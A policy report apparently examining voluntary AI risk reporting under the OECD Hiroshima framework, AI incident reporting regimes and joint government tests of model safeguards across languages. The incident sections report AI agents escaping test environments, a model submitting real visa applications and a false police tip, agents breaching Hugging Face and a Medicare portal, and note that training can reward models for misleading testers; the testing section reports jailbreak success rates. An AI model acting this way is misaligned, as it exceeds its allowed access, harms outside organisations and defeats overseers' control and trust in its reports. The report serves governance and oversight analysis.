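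Companies gave few details partly because many questions took the form "Does your organisation do X?", which is easy to answer with a yes and a general statement. On privacy, for instance, companies tended to report that they had policies but said little about how they removed personal details from training data.

The reports were hard to compare. TELUS Digital, from Canada, marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Data Privacy and AI, a German consulting firm, used its report to outline how it advises clients. Although both filled in the same form, a reader could learn very little about which of them controlled its own AI risks better.

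The reports also differed in scope. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on specific models. A company that reports testing its newest model for bias and finding a problem gives more information than one that reports a policy of testing for bias, but it may look worse.

### Version 2.0 and its three roles

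The OECD ran a second pilot in 2026 with organisations from seven countries and launched version 2.0 on 28 May. According to the OECD (2026), the new version distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers so that each organisation can focus on the questions relevant to its role.

The distinction matters when, for example, one company trains a language model, another builds a legal research tool on top of it, and a law firm uses the tool. The model developer knows what was in the training data but not which documents the lawyers upload, while the law firm knows how its staff check the tool's answers but can't inspect the training data. All three would have faced the same questions in the first version.

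Separating the roles also makes the percentages more meaningful. Suppose 30 organisations file reports and 12 describe how they check their training data. That is 40 percent of all reports, but if only 15 of the organisations train models, it is 80 percent of those that could be expected to describe such checks. The calculation is harder for a large company that has all three roles, because a good answer about its models may not cover how its own staff use AI.

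Version 2.0 also combines tick boxes with written answers for several questions, according to OECD staff in *Inside AI risk management*. Readers can use the boxes to count how many organisations report a practice, and the written answers describe how they carry it out. Participants in the first round had asked for both structured answers and questions suited to their roles.

The new questions on AI agents are a good test of whether this has made answers easier to compare. *Governing agentic AI*, an analysis by OECD staff, covers 31 reports, 26 of them from organisations that build or deploy agents. Twenty of these 26 reported specific ways to identify agents' risks. Eight described assessments that went beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. One very small company wrote that it examines each tool for "what it could do without human action".

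These answers are more comparable than most from the first round, because they concern the same risk and have a clear denominator. But the count of eight probably depends on what organisations chose to write. If only half of those that carry out such assessments mentioned them, the true number would be 16 of 26. A tick box for this practice would reduce this doubt, although it would not distinguish an assessment that took an afternoon from one that took a month.

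### Who has reported

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from 44 organisations, since some filed in both years. The organisations range from Microsoft and OpenAI to the Paris transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School in Korea.

By the launch of version 2.0, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, but only about 20 of them had done so by the end of November. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not. The OECD first asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for inclusion in its next analysis but now gives the deadline as 15 January 2027, so others may still file in time.

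Getting organisations to keep reporting is also difficult. The OECD asks for a new report every year, but 9 of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 had not filed again by the end of November, although all nine reports were by then more than a year old. So far, a government that wanted to track changes in company practice would have two reports from each of 16 organisations, written for different versions of the questionnaire.

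Participation seems to depend partly on encouragement from governments. In 2025, organisations from Japan, which started the process, filed nine of the 25 reports, and French organisations filed none. In 2026, when France chaired the G7 and hosted the launch of version 2.0, French organisations filed 10 of the 35. A rise in the total may therefore reflect encouragement from governments more than a change in how companies manage risk.

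### The dispute over self-reported practices

The best evidence for the framework is about its effects inside companies. Many of Ema and colleagues' interviewees found that preparing a report helped departments coordinate and clarified who was responsible for what. For example, a company might discover while answering a question that nobody has the authority to withdraw a faulty model, which would be useful to know even if no outsider read the report.

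It is unclear how common such benefits are. The interviews covered only Japanese and American companies, and people who have spent weeks on a report may be inclined to think it was worthwhile. Some companies mostly rearranged information they had already published, so they probably learned less. Researchers could test for these benefits by asking companies which procedures they changed because of the questionnaire, then checking the dates of those changes.

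Supporters also hope for a common vocabulary. Muneki Nemoto of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT explains in the *HAIP Handbook* (2026) that his company treats AI risk management as an area for collaboration, not competition. Companies can't easily learn from one another if they use the same words differently, and Ema and colleagues found that "safety", "quality" and "transparency" often differed slightly in meaning between reports. A shared questionnaire doesn't solve this by itself, but Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has written a guide to the purpose of each question and what an answer should contain, which should help companies that use it.

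Critics' most serious objection is that nobody checks whether the reports are true. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not check the substance of its answers. Organisations must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants if the answers turn out to be false or the organisation acts inconsistently with them, but it relies on somebody else to find the problem.

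Publishing the reports lets employees, customers and competitors check precise claims and object to false ones. For example, if a company falsely states that outside experts tested every model it released in 2026, a former employee could disprove it. But a statement that the company "takes a risk-based approach" is almost impossible to disprove, so relying on readers to catch errors gives companies a reason to stay vague.

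Voluntary participation also distorts the picture of the industry as a whole. Suppose half of all AI companies manage risk carefully. If 90 percent of the careful companies file reports and only 30 percent of the others do, 75 percent of the reports will come from careful companies. Someone who treated the reports as a representative sample would greatly overestimate how many companies are careful, even if every report was true.

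The list of missing companies suggests that this is a real problem. No Chinese developer has filed a report, and neither has Meta, although it helped to design the framework. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the design group took part in the first round. Some of the missing companies may have decided that reporting was not worth the effort, or may already publish similar information elsewhere, so their absence does not prove that their practices are worse.

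Defenders of voluntary reporting usually argue that it reaches organisations a law would miss. A legal duty might cover only the largest model developers, whereas the Hiroshima framework has attracted hospital software firms, consultants and a school. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could strengthen the incentive to report by counting a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts. That would probably bring in some of the missing companies, but it would also make exaggeration more profitable, so governments would first need a way to check the answers.

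A third criticism is that the questionnaire covers practices instead of results. A company can have an ethics committee, a testing team and an incident plan and still release a harmful product. Bogen and colleagues point out that the framework is meant to document and compare approaches, not to judge how well they work, and other instruments, such as duties to report incidents, cover some of the harm. Even so, the OECD could ask for a few numbers without turning the framework into a study of societal effects. Companies could report how many models they released in the past year, how many of those outsiders tested beforehand, and how many serious faults they fixed before release.

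Numbers would make it easier to rank companies, and many participants oppose ranking. When Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some attendees objected strongly. The OECD also reports that participants feared a ranking would penalise honesty. This concern is reasonable, because a company that discloses ten faults could rank below one that did not look for any.

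Companies with good practices gain little from reporting if customers can't tell them apart from their competitors, but companies with weak practices may stop reporting if comparison becomes too easy. The OECD therefore has to choose between many loosely comparable reports and fewer reports with more information about each company. It could partly avoid this choice by requiring model developers to answer a few questions precisely and leaving the rest of the questionnaire flexible.

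On the whole, Bogen and colleagues consider the framework a potentially important advance. The Brookings Institution, which published their study, receives money from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one co-author has since joined Amazon's cloud business. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings. It is harder to dismiss the study's criticisms as a product of this funding because they also apply to the donors' own reports.

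### What outside audits would add

A separate American agreement addresses the lack of verification more directly. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its work within set rules, are due by 31 January 2027.

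The accord covers far fewer organisations than the Hiroshima framework, but it includes some that have not taken part in the framework. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have filed Hiroshima reports, while Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have not. Both arrangements are voluntary. The main difference is that under the accord, someone outside the company is supposed to examine what the company does.

Unlike someone who only reads a company's report, an auditor can check whether a procedure exists, whether staff follow it, and whether it works. To check whether it exists, the auditor can read internal documents and ask who has authority to delay a release. This would expose companies that describe plans as if they were current practice.

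To find out whether staff follow the procedure, the auditor can check a sample of cases. Suppose a company reports that it reviews the safety of every software update, and the auditor picks 20 updates at random from a long list and asks for the dated records. If the company skipped the review for 10 percent of updates, the sample has about an 88 percent chance of including at least one missing review (1 − 0.9²⁰). If it skipped only 2 percent, the chance falls to about 33 percent. Sampling is good at finding widespread neglect but can easily miss a rare lapse, which may be the one that matters. A company releases only a few major new models a year, so the auditor could check every one of those.

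Establishing whether the procedure works is harder. An auditor could give the company's testers a model with ten deliberate faults and count how many they find. The count would provide evidence of the testing's quality that no written description could, but only for faults similar to the ones planted.

Companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Until then, an auditor could check whether a company follows its own policies, but a company with hardly any rules would pass, while a company with strict rules would fail if it broke one. The standards will need to be specific enough that two auditors examining the same company reach the same conclusion.

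Auditors also need some independence from the companies that hire them. A company could replace an auditor it finds too critical, or limit what the auditor sees. Governments could reduce this risk by approving auditors, setting the minimum access they must be given, and requiring companies to explain publicly why they changed auditors.

The results could also improve the Hiroshima reports. Bogen and colleagues want companies to state whether anyone has independently audited parts of their report and, if so, who did it, when, and what they found. Ema and colleagues would prefer to keep audits separate from the framework, to avoid discouraging companies from taking part. The OECD could follow both proposals by leaving auditing to others and adding a question about it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could then attach their American auditors' findings to their next reports, and readers could see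 which of their earlier answers the auditors had confirmed.

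## Reports of AI incidents and near misses

An incident report describes what an AI system did in a particular event, what harm followed and who noticed. Such reports offer direct evidence of harm, unlike the Hiroshima framework's questionnaire, in which companies describe how they handle incidents in general. In 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers, several governments set out to collect more incident reports. But the number of reports is a poor indicator unless governments know what share of events people notice and disclose.

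### What counts as an incident

The OECD has proposed international definitions. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
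- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. Hazards include near misses. Suppose a hospital chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. This is an incident if a patient takes the dose and falls ill, and a near miss if a pharmacist spots the error in time. If researchers find in a test that the chatbot often recommends dangerous doses, they have found a hazard but not a near miss, because no patient came close to harm.

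A serious incident involves a death or comparably grave harm. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its ability to cope. Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide what counts as serious, so two countries could classify the same event differently.

The definitions are broad enough to cover misuse by criminals, copyright infringement during training, and damage to a company's finances or reputation. A single total can therefore combine a faked photograph, a fraud and a death. A government would learn more from separate totals for each type and severity of harm.

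### The OECD's reporting form

The OECD followed its definitions with a standard form. For *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), Perset, Aranda and Rispal collected 88 possible questions from four sources, including a public database of AI incidents and the OECD's portal for product recalls. They kept the 10 questions that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 others. Seven of the form's 29 questions are compulsory.

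*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident in Anthropic's tests in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic reported the incident to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

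The table shows how an Anthropic employee might have filled in the form. It includes all seven compulsory fields and some of the optional ones.

| Field | Status | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Compulsory | AI model under test files visa applications on a live government website |
| Description | Compulsory | The events described above |
| How the AI system is related to the incident | Compulsory | Direct cause |
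| Who is submitting the report | Compulsory | An employee of the developer |
| Supporting material | Compulsory | Anthropic's public account |
| Severity | Compulsory | Hazard |
| Type of harm | Compulsory | Public interest or critical infrastructure |
| Date of first known occurrence | Optional | May 2026 |
| Country | Optional | United States |
| Developer | Optional | Anthropic |
| Critical function involved | Optional | Government operations |

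The severity rating could be disputed. If officials lost working days sorting out the applications, someone could argue that the event harmed a public body and was therefore an incident. The number of events is also unclear. The OECD's definition allows for a "series of events", which suggests filing one report, but a regulator who counted each application separately would record 20.

The choice of compulsory fields limits what governments can do with the reports. Date and country are optional, so a report can have every compulsory field filled in and still not show when or where the incident happened. The name and version of the AI system are also optional. If five hospitals reported the same fault but left this information out, nobody could tell whether the reports were about the same product.

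Perset and colleagues kept the list of compulsory fields short to make reporting easier, and they allow organisations that adopt the form to require more. To produce statistics, a government would need to require at least the date, the country and the system's name.

### How the OECD counts incidents in the news

The OECD also runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which finds events in news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process has five steps:

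1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model removes events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
3. The models label the individual articles in the same way. If most articles about an "incident" describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
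4. A model uses three articles from different outlets to write a summary and record details such as the country and the type of harm.
5. Software finds the most similar events already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with one of them.

The OECD counts about 10 AI incidents or hazards a day. It elsewhere gives an average of 30, but only the lower figure fits the monthly totals it has announced. Its Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, told the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that media-reported incidents and hazards had risen from 92 to 324 a month between 2022 and 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026).

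The count is now 3.5 times as high, but this doesn't mean that AI does 3.5 times as much harm. The monthly figure is the product of three quantities:

events counted = events that happen × share that the news covers × share that the monitor recognises

Suppose the monitor recognises every event the news covers. If 460 events happened each month in 2022 and the news covered 20 percent of them, the monitor would count 92. If the news still covered 20 percent in 2025, a count of 324 would mean that 1,620 events happened each month. But if coverage had risen to 47 percent, the same count would mean only 690 events, 50 percent more than in 2022. The monitor's data can't distinguish between these two cases.

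All three quantities have probably changed. More people use AI, so more incidents would happen even if each use were as safe as before. The share of American firms using AI nearly tripled between September 2023 and late 2025, as measured by the Census Bureau's old survey question. A government that wants to know whether AI is becoming more dangerous would need to divide the number of incidents by the amount of use.

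News coverage also follows journalists' interests. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. A theme's share can shrink even as the number of reports about it grows. For example, if a theme fell from 10 to 5 percent of reports while the monthly total rose from 92 to 324, its count would rise from about 9 to 16.

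In November 2024, in the middle of the period that Cormann described, the OECD switched from older machine learning methods to language models to recognise events. It has been relabelling earlier events with the new method, which should make the series more consistent once finished. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles will probably appear as a separate event, so a scandal that stays in the news for months could be counted several times.

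The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents. It plans to add reports that people submit, court rulings and regulators' decisions. These would improve coverage, and a second, independent list could also be used to estimate how many events are missing from both. Suppose the monitor contains 300 events in a month, hospitals and companies report 100, and 30 appear on both lists. The monitor has found 30 percent of the second list, so if it finds the same share of all events, about 1,000 happened. The method works only if the lists are independent. A second list based on news reports wouldn't help because it would tend to miss the same events as the monitor.

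### What the law requires

Laws that require reporting can capture incidents that never reach the news, but the main ones cover only the largest developers and the most serious harms. The table compares three of these laws. Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose models, which New York defines by the money and computing power needed to train them, as Matias and Zhang (2026) explain in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. Most of the other details come from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

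| | EU: AI Act | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| What triggers a report | A "serious incident": death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | Essentially the same as in California |
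| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, the state agency that monitors incidents |
| Publication | No duty to share lessons with other developers | Anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 | No routine publication of individual reports |

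New York's law and a similar one in Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta note that no breakout by an AI agent has clearly met the American definition so far.

A short deadline doesn't guarantee an early report, because it usually runs from when the company discovers the incident. In July 2026, another Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that the company detected it in late September, about two months later, and notified the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline would have sped up the notification by a few days at most. Requiring companies to search their test records at fixed intervals would have made more difference.

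Companies may also delay reporting an incident because they want to finish investigating first. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings. Regulators could reduce such delays by asking for a brief notice within days and a full report later.

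### The Hugging Face case

A breach in the summer of 2026 shows how much the number of official reports depends on legal definitions. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

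It's unclear whether EU law required this. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach didn't lead to death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property, so it arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The AI Office nevertheless judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

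The same event therefore produced a report in the EU but no legally required report in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Differences between the two governments' totals would reflect their definitions and the caution of companies' lawyers more than the safety of AI. An agreed definition would remove the first cause. Each government could remove the effect of lawyers' caution by publishing the number of compulsory reports separately from the number of voluntary ones.

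Much of what the public knows about the breach comes from OpenAI's voluntary decisions to publish a technical report and allow an outside investigation. GovAI says such investigations identified concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

### The US federal process

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, according to Fischer and Presta. Hoefer recounts that in October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, told developers to report incidents with their models at once and repair any harm promptly. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to alert the government to breaches, hacks and similar events.

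The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. Hoefer describes their central term, a "super intelligence control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's safeguards, such as limits on the task or human supervision. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

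The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. If an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions, that doesn't count as a control incident, because the outsider directed the agent's actions.

A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, whereas a near miss in the OECD's sense is an event that almost causes harm. The visa applications look like a control incident under the American guidance because the model had already crossed a boundary. Under the OECD's definition, they look like a hazard if they did no harm. If Anthropic had stopped the model just before it submitted the first form, the event would have been a control near miss and still an OECD hazard. A government that combined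 reports from both systems would have to translate between their categories or count some near misses as incidents.

The agencies also want developers to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, preserve other evidence, find the root cause, write a report and strengthen their controls before they restart a system. Companies can share information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies. These practices could produce much better evidence about why controls fail, but they will provide less evidence about societal effects because they concern training and testing, which happen before most people use a system.

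### Singapore's proposed pilot

Singapore has proposed collecting AI incident reports from users as well as developers. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong presented the proposal on 28 October 2026 at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway. He said that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments, businesses and other organisations use them. He added that "as users, we ourselves encounter serious failures or near misses" (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). These cases may not trigger existing reporting requirements, but others could learn from them.

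Countries that joined the voluntary pilot would first agree on categories of incident and what information to record. They would then explore secure ways to collect and exchange reports, and identify practical difficulties, before considering a wider framework. The exchange would respect security and commercial sensitivities. EconoTimes reported the proposal in *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), drawing on remarks published by the Prime Minister's Office.

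The proposal builds on *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Singapore, 21 other countries and the European Commission signed the call in September. The signatories asked governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and asked UN members to consider a new international institution.

The pilot was still only a proposal when the October meeting ended. Finland and Norway said in a joint statement that interested countries would continue talks between experts on AI safety and security, but they gave no timetable and did not say that the pilot would go ahead.

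If the pilot goes ahead, the OECD's form could save its organisers a good deal of work because it already has categories for severity, harm and the reporter's relation to the system. User reports could be incomplete. A hospital may know that a model gave a wrong answer but not which version it was using or whether the developer had already fixed the fault. The developer may have the technical records but not know that anyone was hurt. A shared reference number for each event would let both add to the same report without revealing everything to each other, and would prevent double counting.

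A small trial could show whether users contribute anything new. For example, 50 hospitals could report faults for six months, and the organisers could compare these reports with what developers already knew. The reports would add little if developers had already recorded nearly all of the faults, but Wong's argument would look strong if they had missed half.

### What critics want to change

GovAI argues that existing laws fail to reveal incidents. The public learned of the recent breakouts from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, government evaluators and companies that rogue agents had breached. Because several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements at the time, this is good evidence of a gap in the laws.

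Its first two recommendations are to make developers report near misses and to include incidents that occur during training, evaluation and internal use. Both would bring in cases like the visa applications, but they would also produce a large volume of reports. If a developer runs a million trials and a model breaks a rule in 0.1 percent of them, a single round of testing produces 1,000 possible near misses. Regulators would need a way to pick out the important ones. For example, they could require individual reports only when an agent reaches a system outside the company, and ask for totals of the rest.

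GovAI also wants independent investigations of events that are serious enough, better ways to trace an action to a particular agent, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, regulators would check that they did so, and other companies would receive the lessons.

GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences of what they disclose, to encourage early and frank reports. Hoefer explains that companies may hesitate without them because a report of exactly what failed, and when engineers knew, could be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. But a broad safe harbour could leave victims without compensation. A narrower version would stop regulators from punishing a company on the basis of its own prompt report, while leaving it liable for the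 harm.

Matias and Zhang object instead that New York's law covers too few systems. The law applies to models that took a lot of money and computing power to train, but the danger of an AI agent also depends on how independently it acts, where people use it and what tools it has. They recommend basing the rules on these factors.

Matias and Zhang are also concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model cannot observe what it does on other people's machines. They therefore want reporting duties for the whole supply chain, including the organisations that deploy a model.

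Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, can also reward it for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. In any reporting system, investigators should therefore trust a record of what an agent did more than the agent's explanation of its actions. Matias and Zhang add that the law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and that no standards exist for incident reports or the analysis that follows. They suggest making reports easier to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

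GovAI's proposals would mostly produce better information about a small number of leading developers. Matias and Zhang's proposals would cover more of the places where people use AI, which matters more for measuring societal effects. However, reports from thousands of small organisations would be harder to check.

### How far the comparison with aviation holds

Wong modelled his proposal on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. The comparison is strongest on the value of near misses, since accidents are so rare that their number is weak evidence of whether safety is improving. Suppose a country has 3 serious AI incidents and 900 near misses in one year, then 2 incidents and 720 near misses in the next. The fall from 3 to 2 could easily be chance, but if the events are independent, the fall of 180 near misses is more than four times the typical chance variation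 of about 40. Even so, the drop in near misses shows an improvement only if people reported the same share of them in both years.

Aviation also encourages reports by separating learning from punishment. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A safety institute with no power to fine companies could fill NASA's role for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine safety-critical industries to draw lessons for the United States. It considers whether reports should go to a regulator and how to combine compulsory reports above a threshold with voluntary channels, and it treats the anonymity of reporters as a separate choice.

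The comparison with aviation is weaker for incident rates. Aviation authorities know how many flights take off, so they can calculate accidents per million flights. No government knows how many times people use AI, and there is no obvious unit to count, because one request to an agent may lead to a single search or to thousands of actions. Developers could supply totals for their own systems, but nobody has them for open-weight models.

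Aviation accidents are also easier to recognise than AI incidents. A crash is obvious, and aircraft carry recorders that help investigators reconstruct it. A person who receives bad financial advice from a chatbot may not discover the mistake for years, or may never connect the loss with the chatbot. Unlike pilots, most users have no training in recognising faults and no professional duty to report them.

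Lessons from AI incidents may also become outdated sooner than lessons from aviation incidents. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, but a developer may replace a model within months, and investigators may learn little about the new model from a fault in the old one. But a developer that hosts its own model can correct a fault for every user at once, while an airline has to repair each aircraft. Fast reporting is therefore even more useful for AI than for aviation, as long as the developer receives the report while the model is still in use.

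### Harms that build up without an incident

Even if every AI incident were reported, the reports would miss some of the effects that governments most want to measure. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, part of its AI Incident Tracker, describes how a language model rates reports from the public AI Incident Database for 13 types of harm, using a five-level severity scale. According to MIT, the scale doesn't capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, "such as labor displacement", because it rates individual incidents. MIT also warns that the reports are voluntary and so subject to sampling bias.

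If 10,000 firms each hired one fewer graduate because AI did some of the work, there would be 10,000 fewer jobs but no incident to report. No firm would have dismissed anyone or broken the law, and no graduate could tell which job would have existed. The fall in young people's employment that the United Nations panel described could have happened this way, and only a comparison of employment records could reveal it.

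The OECD's definition is wide enough in principle to cover some of these harms, since an incident can be a "series of events" and can harm whole communities. Perset and Aranda also recognise that many small incidents can add up to a serious one. But somebody has to notice the series, connect it with AI and file a report. Researchers usually need statistics to detect slow changes in employment, education or trust, so the reports meant to measure these changes would come after statistics had already measured them.

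Incident reports also leave out benefits. If a hospital's AI system prevents 100 medication errors a year and causes 5, the reports will show 5 incidents. An otherwise identical hospital without AI will have no AI incidents but 95 more errors. To decide which hospital is safer, a health ministry would have to count every medication error, whether or not AI was involved.

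## How government AI institutes agree on ways to test AI

Government AI institutes test models directly, and they want a result from one country to mean the same thing in another. Ten members work on this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). They have run joint tests and published their first shared guidance in July 2026. So far they have worked much more on models and safeguards than on societal effects.

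### How the Network works

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. They confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

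The members have different powers. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models, request information from their developers and impose sanctions. France's institute, INESIA, brings together four existing bodies, including the measurement laboratory LNE (2025), and supports regulation but is not a regulator like the AI Office. The American member helps industry develop voluntary standards. The same test result could therefore lead to a penalty from the AI Office but only advice from the American member, so developers have a reason to care how the institutes test their models.

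### What the joint tests found

The Network's second joint test, which members had run by February 2025, compared models' safeguards in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated English prompts into nine other languages, including French, Mandarin Chinese, Kiswahili and Telugu. They gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, copyright violations or breaches of privacy. Others were jailbreaks, which are meant to make a model ignore its instructions. A third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people from the institutes checked its judgements.

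On average, people rated 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards usually worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language. Both models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the lessons about method will stay useful for longer.

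Most importantly, the AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9 percent of labels in Japanese and 15.0 percent in Telugu, and on more than 5 percent in six of the ten languages. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The table uses the Japanese team's counts for four of the harm categories.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 400 | 400 |
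| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable, according to the AI judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable, according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Acceptable, according to the AI judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |

The judge ranked the models correctly but missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and nearly two thirds of the second's. It also put the gap between the models at 7.5 points instead of about 13. The real disagreement between the judge and the people may have been larger, because the people could see the judge's verdicts while they worked and may have been influenced by them.

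A government can't correct the judge's ratings with a single factor, because the judge's strictness varies by language. The judge never rejected a Japanese answer that people accepted, but it sometimes rejected Kiswahili answers that people accepted. A comparison of languages that relied on the judge alone couldn't separate differences in the models' safeguards from differences in the judge's strictness.

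Translation caused other problems. In one prompt, the English word "forge" became a neutral Malay word for "copy", so the Malay request sounded more innocent. Another prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the prompt no longer tested anything for the Canadian team that marked the Cantonese answers. Models also often replied in the wrong language. In one part of the Japanese test, 62 percent of some models' answers were in English.

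Japan and Australia ran their own tests to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Japan reports that jailbreaks in Japanese succeeded 63.7 percent of the time against one model, which implies the model handled about 36 percent safely. The corresponding figure in the joint analysis is about 50 percent for at least one model in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The difference might come from the set-up, the grading or rounding, and an outsider would need both teams' full records to find out which.

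Members changed their methods for the third test, which covered AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that they used two AI judges instead of one, translated the judges' instructions and recorded more about the quality of answers. Singapore again ran tests for the group, while France and Korea tried variations. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

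### From San Diego to the first guidance

The Network's first guidance took about seven months. In December 2025 the American institute hosted members, companies and researchers in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, to discuss what makes a good test. In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, government AI institutes agreed that evaluators should state their purpose before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, check their results for faults, and report how uncertain those results are. They also agreed that headline findings should make sense to non-specialists and that tests should cover different languages and cultures. They had not settled whether every test needs a "risk model",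 a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm. They also left open what to prioritise, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the agreement reflected many efforts by the American agency's AI centre. These included NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests of language models that NIST had recently released for public comment.

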